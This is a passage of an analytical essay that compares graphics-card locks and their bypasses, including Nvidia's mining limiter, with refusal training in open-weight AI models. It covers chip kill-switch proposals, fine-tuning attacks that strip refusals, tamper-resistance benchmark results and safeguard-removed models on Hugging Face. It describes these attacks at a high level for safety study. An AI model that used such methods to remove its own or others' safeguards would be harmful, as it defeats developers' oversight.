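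The objection is more convincing than the headline. TechPowerUp had inspected both programs and found only a few changes from Nvidia's original, and no change to a flashing program can alter code built into a chip. The OSnews reader also pointed out that if someone had broken the signing, Nouveau's developers could write their own firmware again. Two years later, Linux developers were still designing a new driver around Nvidia's signed files. Gaps in the older cards' protection may have let some edits through, but the signing on recent cards was not broken.

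The tools were still useful because many cards have conservative limits on power and voltage, and an owner could now replace these with the limits of a better model. For example, according to TechPowerUp, later versions of the RTX 4090 ran at up to 1.07 volts, and owners could restore the 1.1 volts of earlier versions.

There is no sign that OMGVflash restored disabled shaders on any card. When a reader asked whether an RTX 3080 Ti would gain its missing shaders from the firmware of an RTX 3090, W1zzard answered that fuses, not firmware, set the number of shaders. OMGVflash's developer was more encouraging and invited the reader to try. Forum members would very likely have reported reviving a fused-off unit, so the lack of reports is fairly strong evidence that nobody did it.

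AMD had been signing firmware too. In the replies to btarunr's forum post of the 2023 article, W1zzard said AMD had done so for many years, although on the RX 5000 series the signature covered only parts of the file. Another member who had looked into that series thought the signature protected the card's identity but not its clock speeds and voltages. If so, an owner could make a card faster but couldn't turn it into a different model.

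### The Radeon RX 9070 in 2025

In April 2025, a member of a German hardware forum put the firmware of an RX 9070 XT on an RX 9070. btarunr reported in *AMD Radeon RX 9070 Can be Flashed with RX 9070 XT BIOS* that the card gained no shaders. HotHardware's *Radeon RX 9070 With XT BIOS Mod Enables Faster Clocks* lists 512 fewer than on an XT. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD RX 9070 vBIOS flash offers up-to 20% performance boost*, AMD probably fused off the missing ones.

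The card did gain power and speed. The flashed card drew up to 317 watts, compared with the 220-watt limit Tom's Hardware lists for the ordinary RX 9070. Its clock rose from AMD's nominal 2.52 GHz to around 3.1 GHz, and it ran 15 to 20 percent faster in a set of standard tests. With further tuning it beat an unmodified XT, though it was slightly unstable and one power-saving feature stopped working.

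The RX 9070 could catch up with the XT despite missing an eighth of its compute units because the new firmware more than made up the difference in clock speed. On paper, the XT's lead is about 35 percent, and its higher clock speed accounts for a little more than half of that. Tom's Hardware's *Radeon RX 9070 gains 25% performance in synthetic benchmarks* reports that a later owner gained only 8 to 12 percent in games.

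The borrowed firmware had enabled the missing shaders on the HD 6950 but left the lower power limit in force, whereas on the RX 9070 it raised the power limit but left the shaders off. Tom's Hardware describes two earlier AMD cards, the Vega 56 and the RX 5700, that behaved like the RX 9070, so the change predates 2025.

The flashed card also kept its old name. W1zzard explained that Windows tells the two models apart by an ID that AMD's firmware used to contain, and that AMD had made the ID unchangeable on this generation. He said AMD did this to protect against fake cards. AMD had thus secured the card's identity and its number of working shaders, the features it had most reason to protect, but anyone willing to risk the warranty could still change the power limits.

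### The cards that never unlocked

A history of unlocked cards is bound to make locks look weak, because people write guides to the cards that unlock and remember them fondly years later. Most owners of cards locked by blown fuses never try to unlock them, and those who do leave at most a short forum thread in which someone asks for help and is told that nothing can be done.

*Unlocking with RivaTuner* includes a list of 12 unlockable card models that users compiled from memory. After another user corrected it, half of the entries carried a restriction, such as "AGP only" or a single brand. That user had tried and failed to unlock an X800 GTO that had the wrong chip. The list doesn't show how many models with disabled units it left out.

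People also tend to forget that unlocks worked only on some cards. In the replies to btarunr's report on the RX 9070, one person fondly recalled flashing the X800 Pro into an X800 XT, with all 16 pipelines. W1zzard's 2004 guide said this worked only on the VIVO version. Under Tom's Hardware's report, another reader remembered turning the X800 GTO into an X850 XT, but most X800 GTOs could not be converted this way.

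This bias comes from whole models being missing, whereas the doubt about the HD 6950 table was which owners of a single model reported their results. The known cases are good evidence that people can break a lock in a driver or in unsigned firmware soon after they start looking at it, usually within weeks, but they can't show that most locks fail. Nobody has counted the reduced cards sold since 2002, but the share that could regain shaders must have become small as makers switched to fuses.

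### Proposed locks on AI chips

The same problem now comes up with the chips that train and run AI models, many of which descend from graphics chips. Some researchers want these chips to stop working if they are stolen or smuggled to a forbidden user. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, had earlier proposed doing this in firmware, using the security hardware that chips already have. That would be the quickest method, but an attacker with the chip in a laboratory might need to defeat only one check.

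His newer design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a minor but essential job, such as addition or routing data, that runs only while the block has an allowance left. The allowance is zero when the chip starts and, once topped up, falls with every operation. To top it up, the block generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, who signs a licence for that number with a secret key. The block then checks the signature with the matching public key, which is hardwired into the circuit. Each request has a new random number, so an old licence is useless.

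The chip stops working when the licences stop, even if a thief has disconnected it from the internet, so no one has to send a shutdown signal. To use a stolen chip freely, the thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie argues that his design reverses the usual situation, in which defenders have to stop every attack and an attacker needs only one success.

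The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that each would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. He set out to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Such a project is a much stronger opponent than a hobbyist with a flashing program, and the graphics-card record provides little evidence about it.

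So far this is a design on paper, and Petrie lists several obstacles. New chips take years to develop, and replacing the old ones takes more years. A faulty block could stop a legitimate user's work. The chip would also have to send out about 10 kilobytes of data for each round of licences, which may worry owners who deliberately keep their data centres offline.

Nvidia opposes kill switches in its chips. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber wrote on the company's blog that its chips do not have them and should not. He called kill switches single points of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". His main precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Reber argues that its existence alone damaged trust. He also rejects the comparison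 with a phone's remote-wipe feature, because the phone's owner chooses whether to use that.

Petrie and Reber both warn of a single point of failure, but Petrie worries that a thief will get a locked chip to work, while Reber worries that an attacker will stop chips that ought to work. Using thousands of blocks is a sensible defence against the first threat but doesn't help against the second, because all the blocks depend on the same authoriser. Petrie accepts that anyone who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips, and that a thief who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences. He suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to approve each licence.

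Some of Reber's argument applies less well to this proposal. He objects especially to secret controls, but the owner of one of Petrie's chips would know about the lock, having to pass on the chip's requests for licences. A lock confined to AI accelerators in data centres would also not affect most of Reber's examples of what a kill switch might endanger, which include hospital scanners and air-traffic radar. But owners would still need someone else's continuing permission to use hardware they had paid for, which no fuse or signature check on a graphics card has ever required.

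## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, 2021 to 2022

In February 2021, Nvidia announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would run games at full speed but mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, at about half speed. This restriction applied to only one use, unlike a fuse or a firmware setting, which limits a card whatever its owner uses it for. Nvidia could not fuse off the parts that did the mining, because games needed the same parts.

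Ethereum confirmed transactions through mining at the time. Miners' computers competed to solve a calculation by trial and error, and the winners received new coins. A card's hash rate is the number of attempts it makes per second, usually measured in millions (MH/s). *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that Ethereum miners bought at least 10 percent of all graphics chips made between October 2020 and March 2022. Cards were scarce and expensive throughout that period.

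### Why Nvidia wanted miners to buy something else

Nvidia said its aim was to get GeForce cards to gamers. The announcement, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), also introduced CMP, a separate line of mining cards with no sockets for a monitor.

*NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) describes other motives. Nvidia could charge miners whatever they would pay for a CMP card without raising prices for gamers. Miners also couldn't sell CMP cards to gamers later. When an earlier mining boom ended in 2018, used cards flooded the market and hurt sales of new ones.

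The limited card nearly met McAfee's condition for a profitable damaged good, because it lacked the full mining speed that miners badly wanted and most gamers did not need.

The limit made the card less attractive to miners, but they could still profit from it. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) estimated that an RTX 3060 without the limit could earn about $5 a day in profit. At the list price of $329, it would have paid for itself in a little over two months. At half the profit, this would have taken about four and a half months, or longer for anyone who paid more than the list price. That was still a reasonable investment if the price of Ethereum held up.

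### How the driver recognised mining

Nvidia published few details of how the limit worked. Wuebbling wrote only that the driver detected "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm. Detecting the mining probably wasn't difficult. Smith explained in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060* (2021) that Ethereum mining consists almost entirely of fetching data from random places in memory, which makes it easy to tell apart from games and even from other calculations. AnandTech had not seen the limit slow down anything other than Ethereum mining.

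The heavy use of memory that made Ethereum mining easy to spot was also why miners wanted graphics cards. Some cryptocurrencies use algorithms that depend on memory so that people with ordinary cards can compete with owners of specialised mining chips.

*NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that the driver also looked for indirect signs of mining by checking whether the card had a very narrow connection to the computer and whether a monitor was plugged in. Mining machines often hold many cards on narrow connections with no monitors, whereas a gamer's card normally has a wide connection and a screen.

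Replying to a reader under Smith and Cutress's article, Billy Tallis argued that limiting mining was much harder than enforcing an ordinary hardware limit. Intel can stop customers from overclocking a processor because the chip's speed is easy to measure. Nvidia had to work out what a program was trying to do, which Tallis compared to building an antivirus engine into the driver. Classifiers on AI services have the same difficulty. Another reader answered that Ethereum was an unusually easy target, because its developers couldn't change the algorithm without splitting the currency in two. Both were right, because the algorithm stayed the same but developers of mining software could still change how their programs ran it.

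### The "secure handshake" and Nvidia's own driver

Nvidia first told PC Gamer that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter. It then sent a more careful statement, which PC Gamer quotes in *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*. In it, Nvidia said that "end users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver" because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware. Nvidia did not explain the handshake, but Smith describes signature checks on both the firmware and the driver.

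From the day Nvidia announced the limit, Smith and Cutress thought it might not last long, given how much money miners stood to make. They pointed out that miners needed to defeat only one driver, which everyone with an RTX 3060 could then use.

The limit on the GeForce RTX 3060 lasted less than three weeks before Nvidia removed it by mistake. The card went on sale on 25 February 2021. By 15 March, the German site HardwareLuxx had found that driver 470.05, which Nvidia had released to software developers and Windows testers, let the card mine at full speed. bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) reports that one card's speed rose from 21.7 MH/s to over 41 MH/s with the new driver. A supposed hack involving changes to both driver and firmware had reached only 35 MH/s.

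Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reports that many other sites had copies by then. The handshake could not protect against Nvidia's own mistake, because the driver carried a genuine Nvidia signature and the cards accepted it. The driver also had no expiry date, so miners could keep using it indefinitely.

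The mistake could have done more damage. The driver was for Windows, and most large miners used Linux. It also removed the limit from only the main card in a machine and left any others at half speed, since some of the indirect checks still worked. bit-tech wondered whether Nvidia had intentionally lifted the limit for people with a single card while holding back serious miners. It was more likely an accident, because Nvidia spent the next two months closing the loophole.

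### New cards that refused old drivers

In mid-May 2021, Nvidia began shipping revised RTX 3060s that required a driver newer than 470.05. Smith guessed that Nvidia had blown one or two fuses in the new chips so that they would reject older firmware. The newer firmware would then reject older drivers, and the driver would enforce the limit. Such a fuse only stops the owner from going back to earlier software and does not disable any part of the chip.

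In late May, Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. It could do little about cards it had already sold, because their owners could keep using old drivers. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the new cards carried the label "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, so that buyers would know what they were getting. Nvidia exempted the RTX 3090, which was less popular with miners because it cost $1,500.

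Some companies that built cards with Nvidia's chips were in no hurry to switch to the limited versions. TweakTown's *NVIDIA isn't clear with AIBs on making GPUs gimped for crypto mining* cites an unnamed person at one of them, who said card makers would drag out the change if Nvidia let them, because they expected cards without the limit to keep selling for more. This is a single anonymous account, but Sapphire and PowerColor had been similarly relaxed about ATI's and AMD's locks.

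Even so, cards with the mining limit made up more than 80 percent of shipments of that generation of GeForce chips in the quarter that ended on 1 August 2021, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*. By the following January, nearly all the desktop cards of that generation had the limit.

### How mining software recovered the speed

On 15 August 2021, less than three months after the extended limit took effect, a new version of the mining program NBMiner raised the mining speed of limited cards from 50 percent of full speed to 68 or 70 percent (TechPowerUp, *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs*, 2021). An RTX 3060 Ti could mine at about 60 MH/s without the limit and about half that with it. NBMiner raised the limited speed to 41 MH/s (Liu, *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter, Restores 70% Performance*).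 Another program, T-Rex, used the remaining capacity to mine a second currency at the same time.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that miners would not be able to unlock the cards completely. ForkLog's *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining* quotes her as saying that cards with the limit worked only with Nvidia's own drivers. That requirement did not stop NBMiner, which already worked with the latest official drivers.

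NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, announced a full bypass in early May 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* tested it on an RTX 3080 Ti, whose hash rate rose from 77 MH/s to between 108 and 110. A second company, Kryptex, announced a similar bypass almost immediately. The exceptions were the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, which had a third version of the limit. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports that NiceHash soon reached about 90 percent of full mining speed on those two cards.

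| Date | Event | Mining speed of affected cards |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | RTX 3060 goes on sale with the limit | About 50% |
| Mid-March 2021 | Nvidia's developer driver removes the limit | Full speed, on one card per machine |
| May 2021 | Revised RTX 3060; limit extended to three more models | About 50% |
| 15 August 2021 | NBMiner's partial bypass | 68 to 70% |
| Early May 2022 | NiceHash's full bypass | 100% on most models |
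| Soon afterwards | NiceHash's partial bypass of the third version | About 90% on the last two models |
| 15 September 2022 | Ethereum ends mining | |

Nvidia's careful statement was therefore accurate but not very reassuring. Users had not removed the limiter from the driver, but they had obtained a driver without it from Nvidia and later run mining programs that got past it, without altering the chip or needing a forged signature. Unlike unlocking shaders, these bypasses did not depend on luck. Nvidia had left the mining hardware intact, so no faulty unit could spoil the result, and one download worked for everyone with a supported model.

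Nvidia later used limiters again, for both AI and mining, in the RTX 5090D, a card for the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware. Researchers are also looking for ways to tell remotely what a chip is doing. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that a chip's maker can no longer see how customers use it once it has shipped. The paper proposes four measurements to infer activity, including how a chip performs on tasks that need a lot of memory, and assumes that the chip may be untrustworthy. That assumption is sensible after NBMiner, because miners had both the card and a financial reason to mislead the detector.

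### The theft of Nvidia's data

Between the partial and full bypasses, a group calling itself Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and claimed to have taken more than a terabyte of data. Among other things, it demanded that Nvidia remove the mining limit. According to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked*, published on 3 March 2022, the group released the source code of Nvidia's drivers. It also offered to sell a driver it had compiled without the limit, first for $10 and then for $1 million.

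The group may never have had a working bypass. PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter* found no confirmation of one. If the handshake worked as Nvidia described, cards should have rejected a driver compiled by thieves, unless the thieves had a signing key or some other way around the check. Miners had good reason to be wary, because an "unlocker" released early that year turned out to be malware, according to Cibean's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*.

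There is no direct evidence that the stolen source code contributed to NiceHash's full bypass, though the bypass came about two months after the code leaked. Neither Cibean nor Tom's Hardware mentions the theft in reporting the bypass. Lapsus$ advertised its product for chips numbered GA102 to GA104, while NiceHash also unlocked the RTX 3060, which has a different chip. NBMiner's developers had got most of the way to full speed before the theft. The stolen code could have helped NiceHash with the rest, but someone would probably have broken the limit without it.

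### What a year's delay was worth

Ethereum's developers had long planned to replace mining with a system that did not need powerful hardware, so Nvidia's lock only had to last until then. Few restrictions on AI models have a planned date after which they will no longer be needed.

The change, known as the Merge, made mining Ethereum impossible from 15 September 2022, about four months after the full bypass. Miners could move to other currencies, but Kiffer and colleagues found that five months later these paid only about an eighth of what Ethereum had paid for the same work. At least 12 percent of Ethereum's former mining power was still running. Much of it had moved to Ethereum Classic, which uses a very similar algorithm. The limit might still have worked there, but mining paid so little that it hardly mattered. An RTX 3080 Ti owner later reported 112 MH/s without any bypass software,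 apparently after Nvidia dropped the limit from a new driver (*TechPowerUp's News Posts matching #Ethereum*).

Nvidia missed its target by four months, but those months were worth relatively little to miners. In May 2022, an unlocked RTX 3080 Ti earned about $3.50 a day, so a card bought then would have needed nearly a year to pay for itself. It would have earned roughly $450 before the Merge, well under half its price, so the bypass was useful mainly to people who already owned cards with the mining limit.

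A limited card that mined from late May 2021 until the Merge would have produced roughly a quarter less than an unlimited card. It would have lost half its output for the first 11 or 12 weeks, about 30 percent for nearly nine months, and nothing for the last four months. That is a real deterrent, but a much weaker one than the halving Nvidia had announced.

Whether the limit would last until Ethereum mining ended depended partly on luck, because Nvidia could not control the date of the Merge. In August 2021, Liu expected that the Merge might happen by the end of that year or early in 2022. If it had, mining would have ended before anyone fully bypassed the limit, but Ethereum's developers kept postponing the Merge.

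It is harder to say how many cards the limit diverted to gamers. TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* inferred from the 80 percent share of limited cards that most had gone to gamers, but that share measures what Nvidia shipped, not who bought it. Nvidia said it had "limited visibility" into demand from miners. That claim deserves some scepticism, because the SEC, the US securities regulator, found that during an earlier boom the company had information indicating that mining was a significant factor in its growth. No public figures settle the matter. If miners' share of graphics chips was close to the 10 percent minimum, excluding all miners would have given other buyers only about a ninth more chips, which could have eased the shortage but not ended it.

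Nvidia had less success with its other aims. Its CMP mining cards brought in $266 million in the quarter to August 2021, well below the $400 million it had expected. Two quarters later they brought in $24 million, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*. Smith and Cutress had thought the mining cards would have a more lasting effect than the limit, but they also saw that miners might avoid them because the fastest CMP card mined more slowly than an RTX 3080, used more power, and could not be resold to a gamer.

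The slump that Nvidia hoped to avoid also came. Nvidia reported that its gaming revenue fell 27 percent in the next financial year, to $9.07 billion. This was still about 17 percent more than two years earlier, and without the limit there might have been even more used mining cards for sale. But the limit could not affect the millions of cards already in use without it.

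## Refusal training in models that anyone can download

After miners got hold of a driver without the mining limit, Nvidia could still change the cards it had not yet sold. The developer of an open-weight model can also improve its next model, but it cannot take back one it has published. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made the hosted GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it was an open-weight model, released in August 2025, that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from one website alone.

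Refusal training in a model like gpt-oss is the closest AI counterpart to the firmware lock on the HD 6950. In both cases, the restricted ability is still in the product, and the user has the file that restricts it.

### What refusal training changes

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of pieces. The developer then trains it on a much smaller set of requests and suitable answers. Some of these answers are refusals, and training on them adjusts the weights until the model is likely to refuse similar requests.

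The knowledge survives because this later training depends only on what the model writes. A model that knows a dangerous fact but declines to state it would score as well as one that has forgotten it. Declining is normally easier to teach, since knowledge is hard to remove from a model, as Casper and colleagues note.

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a 2024 paper in which Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. In that respect, refusal training is much more like the HD 6950's firmware setting than like the later 486SX, which had no coprocessor to switch on.

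People can remove refusals by training the model further or by editing its weights. They only need to stop it from refusing, not teach it anything dangerous. A developer can publish a separate filter with the model, but Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable, because users decide what to run on their own computers.

Removing refusal training can be cheap even for a very capable model. In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. That rough figure comes from a single post on a personal blog, about tests by Anthropic. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe those tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells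 competing models, but academic tests on smaller models support the same conclusion.

Unlocking an HD 6950 made the card worth $70 more, so no owner would have paid $1,200 to do it. With a model, a single payment can unlock it for everyone.

### What outside testers found

Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Tamper resistance can therefore only make removal harder. A good defence would make it so laborious that few people could manage it, ideally almost as laborious as training a new model.

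*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, one of the best-known defences. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack on the model and adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves less. The paper described tamper resistance only as a supplement to other measures.

Researchers have since proposed dozens of defences and have often measured their strength by the number of training steps they survive. In each step, the attacker's software runs some examples through the model and slightly adjusts the weights. According to *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which cites Casper and colleagues, papers that introduce a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best defences have lasted only several hundred when other researchers tested them.

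The gap is a rough measure because steps vary in size, but that alone can't explain a difference of ten times or more. The most likely explanation is that designers tend to test a defence against the attack they had in mind, while outside testers, like real attackers, try something else. Nvidia's mining limit failed in a similar way. Its "secure handshake" protected the driver from alteration, so miners changed their mining programs instead.

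TamperBench is an attempt to test every defence in the same way. Hossain and colleagues subjected 21 open-weight models, with up to 8 billion weights each, to nine kinds of tampering, some malicious and some meant to imitate harmless fine-tuning. Five of the models were versions of one of Meta's Llama models to which other researchers had already added defences. For each model and kind of tampering, software tried 40 variations and kept the most harmful result.

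An automated grader scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully they complied and how specific and convincing they were. Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, an attack that ruined the model could still look successful. One model attacked without the limit complied readily, but its score on the general test dropped from 59 to 18 percent, so it would probably have been little use to anyone.

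Even with the limit, all 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Hossain and colleagues also ran a few attacks on two larger models. The one with 32 billion weights reached 0.88, and the one with 70 billion reached 0.93. The harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, but by less than the malicious fine-tuning did. A company that adapts a model to its own work can therefore weaken the model's refusals without meaning to or noticing.

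The team then built seven published defences into three models, using the settings each defence's designers had recommended. On two of the models, four of the seven defences left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score. Two other defences badly damaged the Llama models' general ability and still failed to keep harmfulness down.

These results are strong evidence about refusals in small models but less conclusive about the largest open-weight models, which can have more than a trillion weights. Nothing in the two larger tests suggests that size helps, though. The grader judged only text, and a convincing answer to a harmful request may still be wrong, so a score of 0.9 does not mean the model would be 90 percent as useful to a criminal as an expert would be.

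### Why defences wear off

The developer must choose a defence before publishing the weights, and the attacker can then decide how long to train. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, argue that this order explains most of the failures. They surveyed fifteen defences and found two strategies. One is to hold the refusals in place so that harmful training makes little progress. The other is to let harmful training remove the refusals but damage the model's general ability so badly that the model is useless to the attacker.

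Many defences of both kinds rely on a simulated attack, as TAR does. In a simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that make the following total as small as possible:

L(θ) + λR(θ′)

L(θ) measures how far the model falls short of being safe and useful at release. θ′ stands for the weights after the simulated attack, and R(θ′) is a penalty that grows if the attack succeeds. The number λ sets how much that penalty counts.

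This defence is weak because the developer checks the model only as far as the simulated attack goes. That attack has to be short, since it runs repeatedly during training, and an attacker who trains for longer reaches weights that the developer never checked. Other defences guard against any change to the model up to a certain size, scramble how the model internally handles harmful material at release, or make progress on harmful tasks worsen performance on ordinary ones. All of these defences cover a limited range of changes, and nothing enforces them once the model is released.

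To test this, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and ran the same attack on each at three intensities, for a total of 72 runs. They measured harmfulness throughout, on the same 0-to-1 scale as TamperBench, and kept training well past the point where it usually began to rise. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. In most runs the rise came within the first third of the training. On one Llama model, under the most intense attack, the six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended version.

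The figure of 72 out of 72 is weaker evidence against the defences than it seems, because any increase counted and the smallest was only 0.022. The comparison with the undefended Llama model is stronger evidence, since the defences had made practically no difference there by the end. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, used one set of harmful examples, and tested six of the fifteen defences in their survey. They conclude that most current defences delay removal rather than prevent it, which fits the TamperBench results well.

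Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that simple attacks involving no retraining also worked, to varying degrees, on models with two leading defences, because the models still contained the harmful knowledge.

### Defences that partly held

Three defences did better than the rest under particular conditions. TAR and Booster use simulated attacks, and Booster penalises any progress the simulated attacker makes. VAA trains the model to keep refusing while its weights are slightly disturbed, and concentrates on the examples the model currently handles worst. The TAR and Booster results below come from Hossain and colleagues, and the VAA result comes from Zloczower and colleagues.

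| Defence and model | Conditions | Harmfulness after attack | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR on a Llama model | Full-strength attacks | At most 0.76, compared with 0.88 undefended | General test score of about 18 percent before any attack, compared with 45 |
| Booster on a Qwen model | Weakened attack; specially tuned defence | 0.07, down from 0.56 | Failed against the full-strength attack |
| VAA on the Zephyr model | Continued training at three intensities | Never above 0.069 | General ability of 0.425 at release, compared with 0.664 undefended |

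VAA's result on Zephyr is the most impressive, because harmfulness hardly changed during a long attack. But the defended model had lost more than a third of its score for general ability before anyone attacked it. VAA did not repeat the result elsewhere. On a Qwen model under the most intense attack, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. An attacker might well reject a model in that state, so the defence had some value there, though it only partly protected the refusals.

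TAR lowered the model's scores even more. Some of the drop came from answers that weren't in the required format, but most of it came from wrong answers. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* also warned that honest users might end up with a poor model if their fine-tuning data happened to include some of the restricted material.

The locks on graphics cards had no comparable drawback, since switching off 128 shaders on an HD 6950 did not slow the other 1,408. A developer that publishes weights to attract users will be reluctant to give up a third of a model's ability for a defence that might work, particularly if its competitors are not doing the same.

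Booster's result suggests that a tuned defence that withstands light tampering could at least help with accidental damage from ordinary fine-tuning, or deter people who give up easily. AMD's lock on the HD 6950 was good enough in this sense, because most owners never tried to flash their cards. Such a defence would do much less against a skilled attacker who intends to share the altered model.

Another approach would resemble signed firmware. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes early proposals to encrypt a model's weights and manage the keys on the graphics chip, so that nobody could run or alter the model without authorisation. Nobody has yet shown that this works for the most capable models. It would also move the restriction from the weights back to the hardware, and users who had freely downloaded a model would still need permission to run it.

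### How common altered models are

In July 2026, the model-sharing website Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker. Casper and colleagues also described thousands of text models that people had fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

The count of 6,500 uploads shows that removal is routine, but not how many different models people have unlocked, because uploaders choose the labels and one original model can have many altered versions. The count also leaves out altered models that lack those labels or were shared elsewhere. It doesn't give a success rate either, because few people would bother to upload a model that still refused everything, whereas TechPowerUp's table for the HD 6950 included at least some failed attempts. One uploader claims that an altered model refuses 7.5 percent of harmful requests,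 so even the uploaded models may not be completely unlocked.

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals doesn't necessarily break that rule, because its maker may have had no such purpose. In early October the site took down one altered model that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking, but Stokel-Walker found others with similar descriptions still available. The company did not explain the difference. Taking a model down stops new downloads from that page, but people who already have the file can keep using and sharing it.

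Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering everybody models with the safeguards already removed was different. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, calls the safeguards "censorship" and says that removing them only turns a model into "an answering machine". Arditi, whose research helped make removal easier, said he felt "a bit torn".

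Weidmann is right that downloading an altered model is not evidence of bad intent, but Woodward's point matters more for judging the restriction. Refusal training could still hold back people who lack the skill to remove it, and a public library of altered models takes away much of that benefit.

### A developer that planned for removal

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI ran before it published gpt-oss. OpenAI assumed that someone would remove the model's refusals and tried to find out what would happen next. The equivalent question for a graphics-card maker is whether it would still sell its cheaper card if every buyer unlocked it.

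The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a similar model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the team used OpenAI's best training methods to produce a version that no longer refused. It also trained versions to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

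OpenAI compared these versions with three open-weight models from other developers and with o3, one of its hosted models. It had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The refusals were easy to remove. The refusal rate for unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. On one set of long biology questions, the public version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the biology version eventually beat the human experts' score of about 20 percent. Some of that increase came from extra biology training by OpenAI rather than from ability the refusals had hidden, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement across the biology tests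 to the removal of refusals and to web browsing.

Making the model more dangerous proved harder. The biology version did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the others. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average. Extra training in cybersecurity made little difference, partly because gpt-oss had never refused those test tasks. All versions scored below o3 or level with it, and no model could break into the simulated computer networks without hints.

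OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored as well as gpt-oss, or nearly as well. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

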